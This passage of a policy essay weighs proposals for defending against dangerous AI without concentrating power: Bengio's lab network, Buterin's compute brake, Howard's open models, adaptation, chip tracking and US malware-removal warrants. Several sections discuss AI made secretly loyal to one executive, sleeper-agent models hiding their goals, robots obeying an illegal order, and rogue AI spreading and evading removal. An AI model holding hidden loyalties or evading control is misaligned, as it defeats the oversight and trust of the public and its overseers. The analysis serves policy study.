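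He applies the same test to regulation. Licensing rules that let only a few labs work with the most dangerous AI might give those labs too much power. His own labs would be in that position, so he stresses their mission and governance.

### Secrecy, money and computing power

Secrecy would make the ban on dominance hard to enforce. Someone has to check that a lab is not secretly helping its host country's army, but outsiders would not know the lab's methods or how capable its AI is. Bengio calls for multilateral checks and balances without specifying who could inspect a lab or what would happen if it broke the rules. The other labs would be in the best position to notice a violation, because they would see the lab's research, but they would also have reasons to keep it quiet, since a scandal could threaten their own funding. An outside inspector would need access to the labs' secrets and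 no stake in the network.

The labs would also work closely with national-security agencies to deploy the defenses. If a defense required entering other people's networks, those agencies would probably do it. A ban that applied only to the labs would then leave much of the police-like reach uncontrolled.

Having many labs protects against capture but makes theft easier. Suppose there are five labs, and that each has a 5% chance per year of leaking its secrets and a 5% chance of being captured by a government or faction. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Because the labs share their work, one leak might expose the whole network. The chance that at least three of the five labs are captured in the same year is only about 0.1%. With a single lab, both risks would be 5%.

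That advantage shrinks if the labs' AIs all fail in the same way. Labs that share their methods might all train AI with the same hidden flaw, and the several good AIs that Bengio counts on might then all turn out to be bad. Cotra raises a similar possibility about the American and Chinese militaries. Bengio wants the labs to pursue diverse approaches, which would help, but their approaches would become more alike as they adopted one another's best ideas.

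Bengio does not estimate what the network would cost, which depends on whose AI it has to beat. A group of governments could plausibly outspend terrorists who rely on published research. Keeping ahead of commercial developers would be much harder, because they earn money from each model and can spend it on the next. Pilz and colleagues explained why the largest investor tends to reach new capabilities first, so a network with a smaller budget would usually be behind. Its labs might then have no AI strong enough to stop a rogue AI that escaped from a leading company, or a model stolen from one. Member governments could make companies share their models or computers with the labs, but the labs would then depend on the companies whose power they were supposed to balance.

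### Defense without a central judge

In a November 2023 essay on techno-optimism, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed speeding up technologies that make defense easier without making people depend on a central authority. He called this "d/acc", where "acc" means acceleration and "d" can stand for defense, decentralization, democracy or differential. He thought too many plans to save the world involved giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping the group would use it wisely.

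Buterin's sequel, *d/acc* (2025), argues that decentralization and defense support each other. When attack is easy, someone can offer to protect everybody and then stay in power permanently, but people have less need for such a protector if they can easily defend themselves. Buterin's example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it easier to defend, and he wants technology to give other places the same advantage.

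He also had some evidence that people distrust central control of AI. In nine small polls on social media, he asked whether people would rather delay highly advanced AI by ten years or let a single group monopolize it. A majority chose delay in every poll, whether the monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. The respondents chose to take part, so the polls are weak evidence of what the general public thinks. He also didn't ask about the option of several independent labs, as in Bengio's plan.

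Buterin's clearest examples come from biology. In the sequel he imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Filters already clean the air in most buildings, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the virus after a software update. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and two months later the disease is gone. These defenses work without anyone knowing whether the virus came from nature, a terrorist or an AI. They work only against airborne diseases, though they would also prevent many ordinary infections.

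For computers, Buterin favors software that isolates programs from one another, mathematical proofs that code works as intended, and cryptography that lets people prove they are entitled to a service without revealing who they are. He hopes that a more secure internet would reduce the need to violate people's privacy to pursue individual hackers.

Persuasion is harder to defend against, because people disagree about who the attacker is. Nearly everyone agrees that someone who breaks into a digital wallet is a thief, but many people may sincerely defend a misleading political post. Buterin likes Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that adds a correction to a post when users with opposing political views approve the correction. No official decides what is true, although the company that owns X can still change or remove the feature.

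Public benefits of this kind are hard to sell, and Buterin acknowledges that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. Some private money did follow. An 80,000 Hours interview with him advertised a program for founders of defensive technology companies. The program's organizers received an option to invest $250,000 in each company. That would fund early work on a better air filter, but governments or building owners would still have to pay to install it everywhere.

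Buterin admits that these technologies do not settle what to do about superintelligent AI. He considers having many developers build it, so that no system becomes much stronger than the rest, but doubts that this balance would last. It took deliberate effort for Ethereum's community to reduce the network's dependence on its most popular software from over 70% to under 45%, and a self-improving AI might pull ahead before anyone could organize a similar response. His long-term hope is to connect human brains to computers so that people can keep up, but that would not help if superintelligence arrives within a few years.

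One of his readers objected that smog and damage to the ozone layer, his examples of solved problems, had existed for years before anyone fixed them. A superintelligent AI might not leave people time to learn from the first mistake.

### An emergency brake

Buterin found a related criticism from the AI safety community the most compelling. These critics argued that if human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to rebuild the world's defenses first. They concluded that someone must also slow down the dangerous work. In his 2025 sequel, Buterin offered two ways to slow it, both of which he described as temporary.

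The first measure Buterin considers is legal liability for users, companies that offer AI as a service, and developers. More unusually, he would consider making the owners of equipment pay if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Companies would then have a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories without a central guard watching them. But lawsuits do little to restrain armies, which Buterin thinks are most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI. Lawsuits also come too late if the first disaster is large enough.

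If liability proved too weak, he would support a way to limit computing power in an emergency. Industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures every week, each from a different major international body, at least one of which has no military ties. By withholding a signature, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Consumer devices would be exempt.

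The brake gives its holders much narrower powers than a police force has. They wouldn't need to read anybody's messages or judge which projects are dangerous, and they couldn't quietly exempt a friendly army, because the same signatures would work for all the hardware. But because all three must sign, any one of them could halt nearly all large-scale AI, including the AI that hospitals or cyber defenders rely on. A corrupt official could threaten to do so. The scheme would also need manufacturers everywhere to include the chip and inspectors to check that nobody had removed it.

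Buterin preferred this to a proposal by the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the United States should win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits. He thinks limiting everyone equally is fairer and safer. He expects his brake to provide only a short delay, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now in about five years.

### Open models for defenders

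Unlike Buterin, who would at least slow the strongest AI in an emergency, Jeremy Howard, of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, wanted as many people as possible to have it. In May 2023, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* from the history of technology that its greatest risks come from the people who control it. Two months later, Howard (2023) applied this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* to a white paper that proposed safety standards and licenses for developers of the most powerful models.

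Howard distinguishes having a model from using it through a company's service. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can build a computer that is useless for blackmail. A safety regulator would therefore have to keep the full model away from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT. A few people inside the company would still have the full model, and would know more about it than the officials regulating them. Howard thinks that if AI became powerful enough, these people might end up with more power than any state.

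Howard expected people who were denied access to steal models, bribe employees, or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train one in 2023. He also expected ambitious people to seek jobs at the licensed companies and on the licensing board. In his view, restriction would draw the wrong people to the most powerful positions and still fail to stop the models from spreading.

Howard also argued that licensing leads to mass surveillance. In 2023 the world had more computing power in gaming machines than in AI data centers, and volunteers could combine their machines over the internet to train a model. To prevent this, governments would have to watch personal computers. This argument is good against a ban that has to be complete, but weaker against a brake like Buterin's, which would leave home computers alone and aim only to make dangerous AI slower and harder to build.

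Instead, Howard would regulate how people use AI. Anyone who connected it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would need safety checks beforehand. He would also harden the infrastructure. If a small DNA printer could make a dangerous pathogen, securing all such printers would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than controlling all the world's computers. He adds that AI should be able to find the weak points for defenders, because an AI has to find a weak point before it can exploit it.

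The argument is clever, but it assumes that the defenders' AI is at least as good as the attacker's. It also covers only finding weaknesses. Defenders have to secure every printer, while an attacker can use a single unsecured one as soon as he finds it.

Howard's answer to the first problem is to publish powerful models so that security experts and biologists everywhere can use them. Most people are not malicious, and he thinks a large and varied community would find and counter more threats than a handful of employees could. Publishing the models would also reduce the public's dependence on a few suppliers. The approach suits software well, since one person's patch can protect millions of users. It suits biology less well, because a vaccine takes much longer to make and distribute than a patch, and an attacker can use the published model in the meantime.

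Howard covers loss of control less than any other threat. He regards a model as a mathematical function that cannot cause harm until somebody uses it, and so sees no danger in development itself. The white paper argues that dangerous abilities could appear unexpectedly, and that regulators who waited until deployment might be too late. A developer may also use a new model internally, with access to the company's computers, long before selling it. Rules about use could cover this if they applied to a developer's own work, but regulators would then have to look inside its laboratory.

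One of the white paper's lead authors later replied that the paper had acknowledged Howard's concerns, but agreed that it should have discussed centralization more. At a seminar, he and others had asked Howard whether he would still publish an AI system if it turned out to resemble an atomic bomb more than the right to vote. Howard had answered that AI is not like an atomic bomb. That answer leaves open what to do if he is wrong, just as supporters of licensing have to work out what to do if the licensed companies abuse their position.

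### Adapting to AI that has already spread

Howard and his opponents were arguing mainly about who should have powerful AI. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues asked what society could do once many people had it. They defined adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion, and compared it to building flood defenses in addition to cutting carbon emissions.

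They recommend it because restriction gets harder over time. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 took.

Bernardi and colleagues' framework divides the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Regulators usually act on the first two stages. The framework's three forms of adaptation (avoidance, defense and remedy) cover the later ones.

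Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company could avoid some attacks by making employees' contact details harder to find. It could defend against others by training staff and letting only a few people open sensitive files. It could also limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers. The company can do all this itself, without knowing which AI the criminal used.

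Bernardi and colleagues apply the framework to three larger threats, though they offer the measures as illustrations and do not rank them:

- **Election manipulation:** Labels showing where a video came from can help voters recognize fakes, and a government could rerun an election in an extreme case. Requiring social media users to prove that they are human would stop some automated accounts, but it would also give someone the power to decide who may speak.
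- **Cyberattacks on infrastructure:** Hospitals can install backup power and cities can practice restarting the electricity grid. Detecting intruders and prosecuting them across borders is policing.
- **Loss of control to AI decision-makers:** Laws can require human approval of important decisions. If harmful AI systems had already taken over important roles, government agencies would have to remove them, which would require the power to investigate and overrule the organizations using them.

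Adaptation therefore reduces the need for policing without removing it. It is most useful where society can survive the first attack and recover, and least useful against sudden, irreversible harm. It can also be slow even when the danger is clear. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on the known harms of smoking. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on AI, not a replacement for them.

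They also argue that governments should encourage the leading companies to provide defensive AI while these companies' systems are still ahead of widely available ones, so that defenders can fix software flaws before others find them. They say companies should release new models in stages to give society time to prepare. Under this plan, hospitals, utilities and software firms would do much of the defending, but the developer would choose which of them got the new model first unless governments set the order.

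## 2024 and 2025: how a defensive lead could become a seizure of power

A developer that offers its newest model to hospitals and utilities first has already had it to itself for a while. In April 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI, published a report on how people in that position could use AI to take over a country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, who wrote it, think a few people, or even one, could do this in an established democracy. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking and political strategy, which no system did when they were writing.

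The report names three dangers: "singular loyalties" (an AI workforce that openly answers to one leader), secret loyalties, and exclusive access. It is about coups in general and only partly about AI defense. But anyone attempting one of these would normally face awkward questions from employees, auditors or legislators, and a mandate to defend the country against dangerous AI would give them plausible answers.

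### AI that obeys one leader

Suppose AI-controlled drones attack a country, its police are too slow to stop them, and the government buys AI drones of its own. The head of state has a reasonable claim to decide whose orders those drones follow. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the army trains robot soldiers to obey both the law and the head of state but doesn't settle which comes first, because a rival power is threatening and everyone wants the robots quickly. The omission matters only when the head of state gives an illegal order, and by then the army has few human soldiers left to refuse it. The threat has justified buying the robots, rushing the tests and leaving people out of decisions that must be made in seconds.

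Forethought doesn't expect AI to be loyal to leaders by default, because people will push for systems that put the law first, particularly in the army. But the law is sometimes unclear, and in a constitutional crisis different authorities may each claim that it supports them. An army expecting an attack within minutes is also unlikely to want robots that pause to check whether an order is constitutional.

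This danger comes almost entirely from AI used in policing and military work. An AI that only patches software would be of little use for arresting legislators. Armies tend to buy new technology slowly, which might give others time to object. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar agreed that procurement is slow but found this worrying, because an army with little practice at vetting AI may have to adopt it in a rush. Hadshar added that a single battalion has sometimes been enough for a coup, when everyone else believed it had already won.

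### Loyalty that only its owner knows about

In Forethought's account of secret loyalties, a chief executive replaces human researchers with obedient AI, then orders that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation builds the loyalty into its successor, until some of these systems control weapons. Researchers had already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, but Forethought judged in 2025 that this kind of deception was still basic and easy to discover. Detection will improve along with deception, so secret loyalties may not stay hidden.

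A defensive mandate would help them hide the loyalty, because the company could refuse to show outsiders its training data and methods on the grounds that attackers might learn from them. That concern may well be valid, and Bengio wanted his nonprofit labs to keep their defensive methods secret for the same reason. But an auditor who sees only the finished model may have little chance of finding the loyalty, so Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the code and the record of changes to that code.

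The company can also ask customers for deep access to their networks, which its AI needs to defend them but could exploit if it had a hidden loyalty. If the company is far enough ahead, nobody else has an AI good enough to examine its AI. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that an army in this position might struggle to vet its supplier even with plenty of time and the best intentions.

Limiting the AI to hardening systems would not remove this danger. A model that writes patches for thousands of companies could leave a few holes that only its owner knows about. Forethought therefore wants several parties to watch how AI that can hack is used, even when it is used for defense.

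### The strongest AI for a few

Exclusive access is dangerous even if every AI does exactly what its users think it does. Forethought expects companies to keep their models' most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons research, off the public market for safety reasons, and to release others only after a delay. Access may also narrow inside the company. Many employees use strong models with few restrictions because their research requires it, but they won't need that access once AI does the research. A chief executive could still demand unmonitored access to work faster, and a president could demand it on grounds of national security.

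A developer can protect people from an AI that can break into almost any system by restricting it to a small group, but that group can then use it to break into those systems. Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government centralizes AI development for security, and only the president and a few officials can use its best hacking tools. When the legislature opposes the president, he uses the tools to break into the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law.

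Even Forethought recommends giving new hacking abilities first to a small group, the people who secure critical systems, and to others later. It would have several independent parties share and monitor the access, so that nobody has it alone.

The three dangers also reinforce one another. In another scenario, Nathan Reeves runs a single American AI project meant to protect national security and replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into weapons, and his private AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The scenario ends with his robots surrounding the White House.

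The story is fictional, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a coup is. But Reeves moves toward one for a believable reason, which is that he wants to keep a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands. Forethought suspects that many people who would seize power would do so only if they happened to get the chance. A defensive project could give that chance to someone who never planned to seize power.

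### How six months becomes five years

All of this is more dangerous when the defender's AI is far ahead of everyone else's. Cotra fears that a lead of a few months could grow that large, and a simple calculation shows how this could happen.

Suppose a company's AI is six months ahead of its rivals' and then makes the company's research ten times faster. Over the next six months, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in sixty months at the old pace. A rival still working at the old pace only reaches the point where the company sped up. The rival is still six months behind by the calendar, but its AI is now five years of ordinary progress behind the company's.

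If the lead is L months and the leader's research runs r times faster than the rival's, the gap after t months is L + (r − 1)t. This holds until the rival reaches the leader's starting point, when the gap is rL. The table shows how a six-month lead grows.

| Speed of the leader's research | Gap after 1 month | Gap after 3 months | Gap after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pace | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
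| 2 times faster | 7 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 5 times faster | 10 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 10 times faster | 15 months | 33 months | 60 months |

If the rival then speeds up just as much, the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink. The leader would have to slow down for the rival to catch up.

One objection is that researchers test ideas by running experiments on chips, and faster thinking does not make the chips faster. If experiments take up half of all research time, an AI that does everything else ten times faster makes research overall only 1.8 times faster. The six-month lead would then grow to about 11 months of progress instead of 60. If experiments take up only a tenth of the time, research overall is 5.3 times faster and the lead grows to about 32 months.

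Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* gives reasons to expect a large speedup anyway. A company could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, and they could improve training methods, data and model designs without waiting for new hardware. But they would have to share the existing chips for their experiments, so the size of the speedup is very uncertain.

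Leaks could also erase the lead. If a spy copied the leader's model three months into the tenfold speedup, the 33-month gap would close immediately, provided the spy's employer had enough chips to run the model. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that even the wartime atomic bomb project leaked to the Soviet Union. The possibility of a leak might reassure people who fear a single dominant company, but it is less reassuring to those who fear what the thief would do with the model.

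Rivals may also speed up before they catch up. If they could buy or build AI that made their research five times faster from the start, they would reach the leader's starting point in about five weeks. If they then matched the leader's speed, the gap would peak at 12 months of progress instead of 60. This is a strong argument for Cotra's rule that companies must sell the models they use internally.

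So far the followers have kept up fairly well, with open-weight models lagging by several months. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 newsletter article, Anthropic had an especially strong lead in coding tools, which Mythos seemed to secure. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Anthropic's Opus 4.7 in most people's opinion, and many insiders were switching back to OpenAI for coding and research. However, Opus 4.7 was not Anthropic's strongest model, and outsiders cannot easily compare models that companies withhold from the public.

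These measurements may also be too early to settle the matter. IFP, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 saying their companies were close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, short lags up to now are weak evidence about what will happen once automation speeds up research.

A lead could also last without one. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulated competition between two economies thousands of times under different assumptions. In some runs the follower caught up. In others even a modest lead kept growing, sometimes because widely used AI learned from the work it did or earned money that paid for more hardware. The follower had a much better chance of catching up if it acted while the gap was small. Sytsma assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and works reliably,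 so the simulations are better for showing how leads grow than for predicting whether one will.

### The entente

Some people want one or more democratic countries to have such a lead. In October 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a plan for this in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his plan, a coalition of democracies would get ahead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries, and would use it to achieve "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries did better by joining than by competing. Amodei called this strategy the "entente", a term RAND also uses. He hoped it might lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

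The plan resembles Karnofsky's idea of offering defensive products only to states that accept regulation, but on the scale of the world order. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the plan fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. Its weakest point is that it could concentrate power inside the coalition. Katzke and Futerman observe that an AI able to overpower China's army would give whoever controlled it a similar advantage over other Americans. The controller might be a company, a project director or a part of the security establishment. The project would also have to move quickly and in secret, so voters and legislators would have little say in the outcome.

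Amodei has since qualified his position. The Decoder reports that in January 2026 he said democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

Katzke and Futerman think a race is avoidable because each country would rather nobody build superintelligence than win a race to build it. In their example, two countries get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 point each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p points from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%.

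That result holds only if the prize for winning is small. If winning alone were worth 8 points, a country would have to be at least 33% confident that the other would hold back before holding back itself. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be the better choice. Katzke and Futerman assign the prize a low value because the winner might start a war, lose control of its AI or destroy its own democracy in the process. But a leader who expects to control the winning AI personally may value the prize far more than the country's citizens do, and leaders usually decide whether to race.

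### Watching rivals and tracking chips

*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, relies on states deterring each other with threats of sabotage rather than on one side winning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this standoff to nuclear deterrence and call it "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state would spy on its rivals' AI projects. If a rival made a bid for dominance, the state could secretly spoil the training run or, in the extreme, bomb the data center. To keep this from turning into a war, governments would announce in advance what they would respond to and how, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

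Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect terrorists to respond to deterrence as states do, so they propose keeping dangerous AI from them. Governments would track shipments and stocks of advanced chips, add features that report a chip's location, and check that owners had taken obsolete chips out of service. Developers would guard their models against theft and block malicious requests.

A register of chips is a fairly mild form of surveillance, since it records where a chip is but not what its owner computes. Sabotage is more intrusive, because every major power would need the ability to enter and disable other people's AI systems, giving intelligence agencies police-like reach. Having several such powers would protect the world against any one of them but would do much less for their citizens, since a foreign government has good reason to sabotage an AI that threatens its own survival but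 little reason to sabotage one that another state uses only to watch its own people. The tools that can disable a foreign data center would probably also work on a domestic rival's.

### One project or several

A government that wants to win an AI race or protect its AI from sabotage may be tempted to merge its companies' AI projects. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to be the first to develop AGI. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Davidson and Hadshar, examined whether such a merger would be wise.

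Merging the projects would stop Western companies from racing one another. But regulators could also restrain that race, and competing companies sometimes expose flaws in each other's systems. Merging could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooled chips might give it a bigger lead and more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and a large government program might be slow and bureaucratic.

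A single merged project with government security would be harder to steal from, but also a much more valuable target. Katzke and Futerman describe a related dilemma in which rivals keep up if they can steal the work and have more reason to attack if they can't. They add that putting everything in one secure place makes it easier to destroy in a single strike.

A single project would more clearly concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to recognize wrongdoing, and no competitor would force the project to sell its best models. It would also work more closely with the president. Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt and sell the project's models and restricting the project's political lobbying. But the government could later drop these rules, whereas companies with competitors must keep selling good products or lose customers.

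If several AI projects used their systems to monitor one another's, a flaw or secret loyalty in one would not compromise every defensive system at once. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a scenario without this protection. The American government merges AI development under a council, and the leading company, Apex, supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Both subtly favor Apex, and less advanced AI cannot detect the bias.

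Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that centralization would do more harm than good because it concentrates power, but they are very uncertain and say nobody should be confident that it would be good. Keeping several projects is the better default for someone who mainly fears a coup, but it is harder to defend if each additional project is another place from which dangerous AI might escape.

### Toner's case against nonproliferation

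Much of the case for restricting AI rests on keeping it from criminals and terrorists. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner's 2025 reply to Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that this cannot work for long. Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, agrees that AI may help people attack infrastructure or release new diseases, and that a single attack could kill millions, but she objects to trying to contain the relevant abilities indefinitely.

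A government that wants to watch the most powerful AI of the day can concentrate on the few organizations with enormous computing clusters. A terrorist, however, needs only AI with a fixed level of ability, which soon becomes cheap to obtain. Toner says that something that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

She asks readers to imagine that bombs needed less and less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military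 confrontation, even though enriched uranium gave inspectors a physical bottleneck to control.

Toner calls the time before an ability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help utilities improve their security, put the newest models into defensive software, tighten screening of DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. She favors modest delays to lengthen the buffer and better forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do. Many of her measures don't require AI, which weakens the claim that only the strongest AI can protect people from other AI.

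The developer has exclusive access during the buffer, so lengthening it also gives a potential usurper more time. Faster research makes matters worse. If only the leader speeds up tenfold, everyone else still has six months to prepare, but the leader ends up five years ahead. If all developers speed up tenfold, the leader's advantage stays the same, but the other developers do six months' work in about 18 days, which is too little time for any hospital to replace its vulnerable computers.

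Toner concedes that adaptation might fail if AI advances very quickly or several new threats arrive at once. She also doesn't claim it would work against AI that tries to take over on its own, since people have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than they are.

Biology may be the hardest case for her approach. Security experts had long known roughly what an AI would need to do to become a dangerous hacker, but SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* warns that in biology policymakers may not know what should count as dangerous. They could waste much of the buffer before realizing that it had begun. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the danger keeps growing until AI is strong enough to eliminate it. Getting through that period as fast as possible would then minimize biological risk, but it would increase the risk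 of an AI takeover. The essay also considers letting an elected government control the AI while the AI controls everyone else. It describes this as uncomfortably close to totalitarianism, because people would have a say in their lives only when they voted.

This is a serious objection to waiting for each new danger and then adapting, but a weaker one to preparing early. Stockpiles of masks and drugs that work against many viruses are useful whichever virus appears, and governments can pay for them before any model can design a virus. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, and that it was time to start preparing.

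## 2016 to early 2026: the legal powers a defender would inherit

Unlike stockpiling masks, removing a dangerous program from a stranger's computer involves a search, which takes legal authority. The United States has built up much of that authority over the past decade. A single judge can now approve a search of thousands of privately owned computers at once, and the FBI has used such warrants to delete hostile software without asking the owners. AI companies don't need a warrant to scan their users' conversations and report some of them to the police, and they already do both.

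### One judge for thousands of computers

American officers who want to search private property usually ask a magistrate judge for a warrant. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure governs these warrants, and until 2016 it generally limited judges to authorizing searches within their own federal district. That limit caused problems for computer searches. In 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures*, a magistrate judge in southern Texas refused to let the Justice Department search a computer remotely because the department could not establish where the computer was.

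Botnets, which are groups of infected computers that criminals control together, posed a different problem because their victims may be spread across the country's 94 federal districts. The Justice Department warned that botnets might become "too big to investigate" if agents had to apply to a court in every district.

The department proposed a change to the rule. A committee of the federal judiciary took written comments and public testimony on it, in a process that lasted three years by the account of Caldwell, in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*. The amended rule took effect on December 1, 2016. It lets a judge approve remote searches beyond the district in two situations, which Coppage, in *The New Rule 41*, describes:

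- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is.
- Investigators are pursuing a botnet that has damaged computers in five or more districts without authorization.

Agents still have to show probable cause and describe what they want to search. But Google and civil liberties groups objected that the amendment gave the government overly broad powers to hack computers across the country, as Abdollah (2016) reported in *New rules on warrants for online devices divide officials*. Congress could have stopped it but did not.

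An AI that broke into computers around the country and copied itself onto them would fit the second situation well. An AI that rented its computers with stolen money might not, because it would not have damaged the machines it ran on. In that case, investigators could use the new rule only if the AI had hidden its location.

### Deleting malware without asking

The FBI's 2021 operation on Microsoft Exchange servers, which organizations use to handle their email, shows how such a warrant works. Early that year, hackers exploited unknown flaws in Exchange and left behind "web shells", small programs that let them return later. Many owners cleaned their servers after public warnings, but the FBI found that hundreds of shells remained at the end of March. In April it removed those belonging to one hacking group. It kept copies of them and sent a command through each shell that made the server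 delete that shell. The Justice Department said the command identified the shell by its unique file path.

A later operation targeted PlugX, a program that let hackers control infected Windows computers and steal information from them. American officials said China had paid the hackers to develop it. The FBI worked with French authorities and the French security company Sekoia.io to send infected machines a command to delete the program. According to the Justice Department, the FBI first tested the command and found that it did not interfere with the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of their files.

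| | Exchange servers, April 2021 | PlugX, August 2024 to January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked | FBI and Justice Department | FBI and Justice Department |
| Who approved | A magistrate judge in Houston | A federal court in eastern Pennsylvania, through nine warrants |
| Machines cleaned | Hundreds of servers in the United States | About 4,258 computers and networks in the United States |
| Owners' prior consent | None | None |
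| How owners were to learn of it | Emails from the FBI afterwards | Notices through their internet providers afterwards |

The FBI kept the PlugX operation quiet because the hackers might otherwise have changed their methods, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The article calls such removals common practice now. Many of the machines were home computers. The Record reported that the government could delay public disclosure from August until January, so some owners may have had no chance to object until months after the FBI's command.

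Both operations were a very narrow form of policing. The agents knew which program they wanted to remove, could describe it to a judge, and had a command that removed only that program. They did not secure the computers against new attacks. In 2021 the Justice Department warned that Exchange owners might still have to fix the original flaws and expel hackers from their networks.

A rogue AI would probably be harder for an AI guard to remove than the PlugX malware was. It might rewrite its own files, hide inside a legitimate program, or remove any command that could delete it, so the guard would have to search much more of each computer and judge what it found. The guard would also have little time. The PlugX warrants ran for about four months, while the exercises at RAND imagined an AI spreading through machines worldwide within days. A judge could approve a broader warrant in advance, but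 would then know less about what the guard was going to do.

The judge who approves an operation like these hears only from the government, as usually happens in the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance, and the operation gets little review afterwards. A defendant who is prosecuted with seized evidence can challenge the search at trial, but there is no trial if agents just delete a program and leave. An owner would have to notice the operation, object and sue. Few people would do that over the removal of a Chinese hacking tool, though they might care more if a guard had disabled their own AI by mistake.

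### What companies can do to attackers

Private companies have disrupted botnets too, usually with a civil court's permission. In February 2010 Microsoft sued the unnamed operators of Waledac, a spam botnet, and a federal judge in Virginia ordered the disconnection of 277 domains used to control it. The infected computers kept their malware but could no longer get instructions through those domains. In other cases Microsoft has taken over the domains itself, so infected machines contact Microsoft instead of the criminals.

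The method does not require entering anyone's computer, but it can still harm bystanders. In June 2014 a federal judge in Nevada let Microsoft take control of domains belonging to No-IP, a company whose service was used by criminals and many ordinary customers. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but a technical error also cut off legitimate users. No-IP said millions were affected. It had no chance to contest the order beforehand. Microsoft returned the domains within days.

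The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to enter or damage someone else's computer without authorization. In early 2026 it had no exception for victims who strike back. A House bill to let companies pursue intruders into other networks was introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but never passed. An American frontier developer could therefore watch its own systems, close attackers' accounts and tell the FBI what it had seen, but without a court order or the owner's consent, it could not legally send its AI into an attacker's server.

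Windows already removes known malware from its users' computers under terms that few of them read. A developer whose AI managed security for thousands of companies could get the same sort of consent, and would then need neither a warrant nor a change in the law to enter their machines. This is a much easier way to get police-like reach than obtaining public powers, and customers who depended on the service would find it hard to withdraw their consent.

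### Watching what users type

AI companies already search communications on their own services. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) explained that when the company detected users who were planning to harm others, it sent their conversations to a small team that could ban accounts. If reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI might tell the police. It did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, reported that many people were furious to learn that the company was scanning their chats at all.

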